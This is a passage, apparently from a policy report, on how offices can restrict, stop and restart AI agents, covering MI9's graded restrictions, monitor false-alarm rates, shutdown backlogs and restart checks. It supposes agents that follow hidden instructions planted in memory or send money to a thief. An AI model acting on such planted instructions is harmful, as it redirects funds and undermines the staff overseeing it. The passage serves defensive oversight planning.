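Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that leaves the bank exposed to losses because it has completed only part of a series of trades. A benefits agent might have deleted an old account number but not yet entered the new one. MI9 therefore has four levels of restriction short of an emergency shutdown:

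- **More monitoring:** the agent continues, but a person checks its high-risk decisions.
- **No new plans:** the agent finishes its current task and then waits for a review.
- **Fewer tools:** the agent loses some functions, or can read records but not change them.
- **Isolation:** the agent runs in a closed environment, where its actions have no real effect.

Milder restrictions make sense when an alert is uncertain. If a monitor wrongly flagged one session in 1,000, April's traffic on GenAI.mil would produce 180 false alarms a week. Suspending an agent each time would quickly turn users against the monitor, but asking a person to check the agent's next action might be tolerable. If an agent is sending money to a thief, the office should stop its payments immediately and investigate afterwards. Officials could approve such automatic stops in advance, as the Army already does for some defensive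 responses.

Stopping the agents becomes more disruptive as an office comes to depend on them. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, and its agents handle most of them, but it has kept enough caseworkers to process 400 a day by hand. A five-day stop would leave 3,000 claims waiting. If the agents and caseworkers could together process 1,400 a day afterwards, clearing the backlog would take another seven or eight working days.

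A manager who knows this may hesitate to stop the agents even when there is good reason to. The office can make the decision easier by keeping enough trained staff for urgent claims, practising a shutdown and deciding beforehand which payments must continue. The office should include the yearly cost of these precautions when it estimates how much the agents save.

Restarting an agent should require evidence that staff have fixed the fault. In Shajari's test, authority returned once the market was back to normal, which is reasonable when the market was the only problem. If an agent has followed a hidden instruction, staff should find the instruction, remove it from the agent's memory and test the agent again, even if a week has passed without incident. Approvals from before the stop should stay cancelled after the restart. In Shajari's design they do, because the restored authority gets a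 new version number even if it is otherwise identical to the old one.
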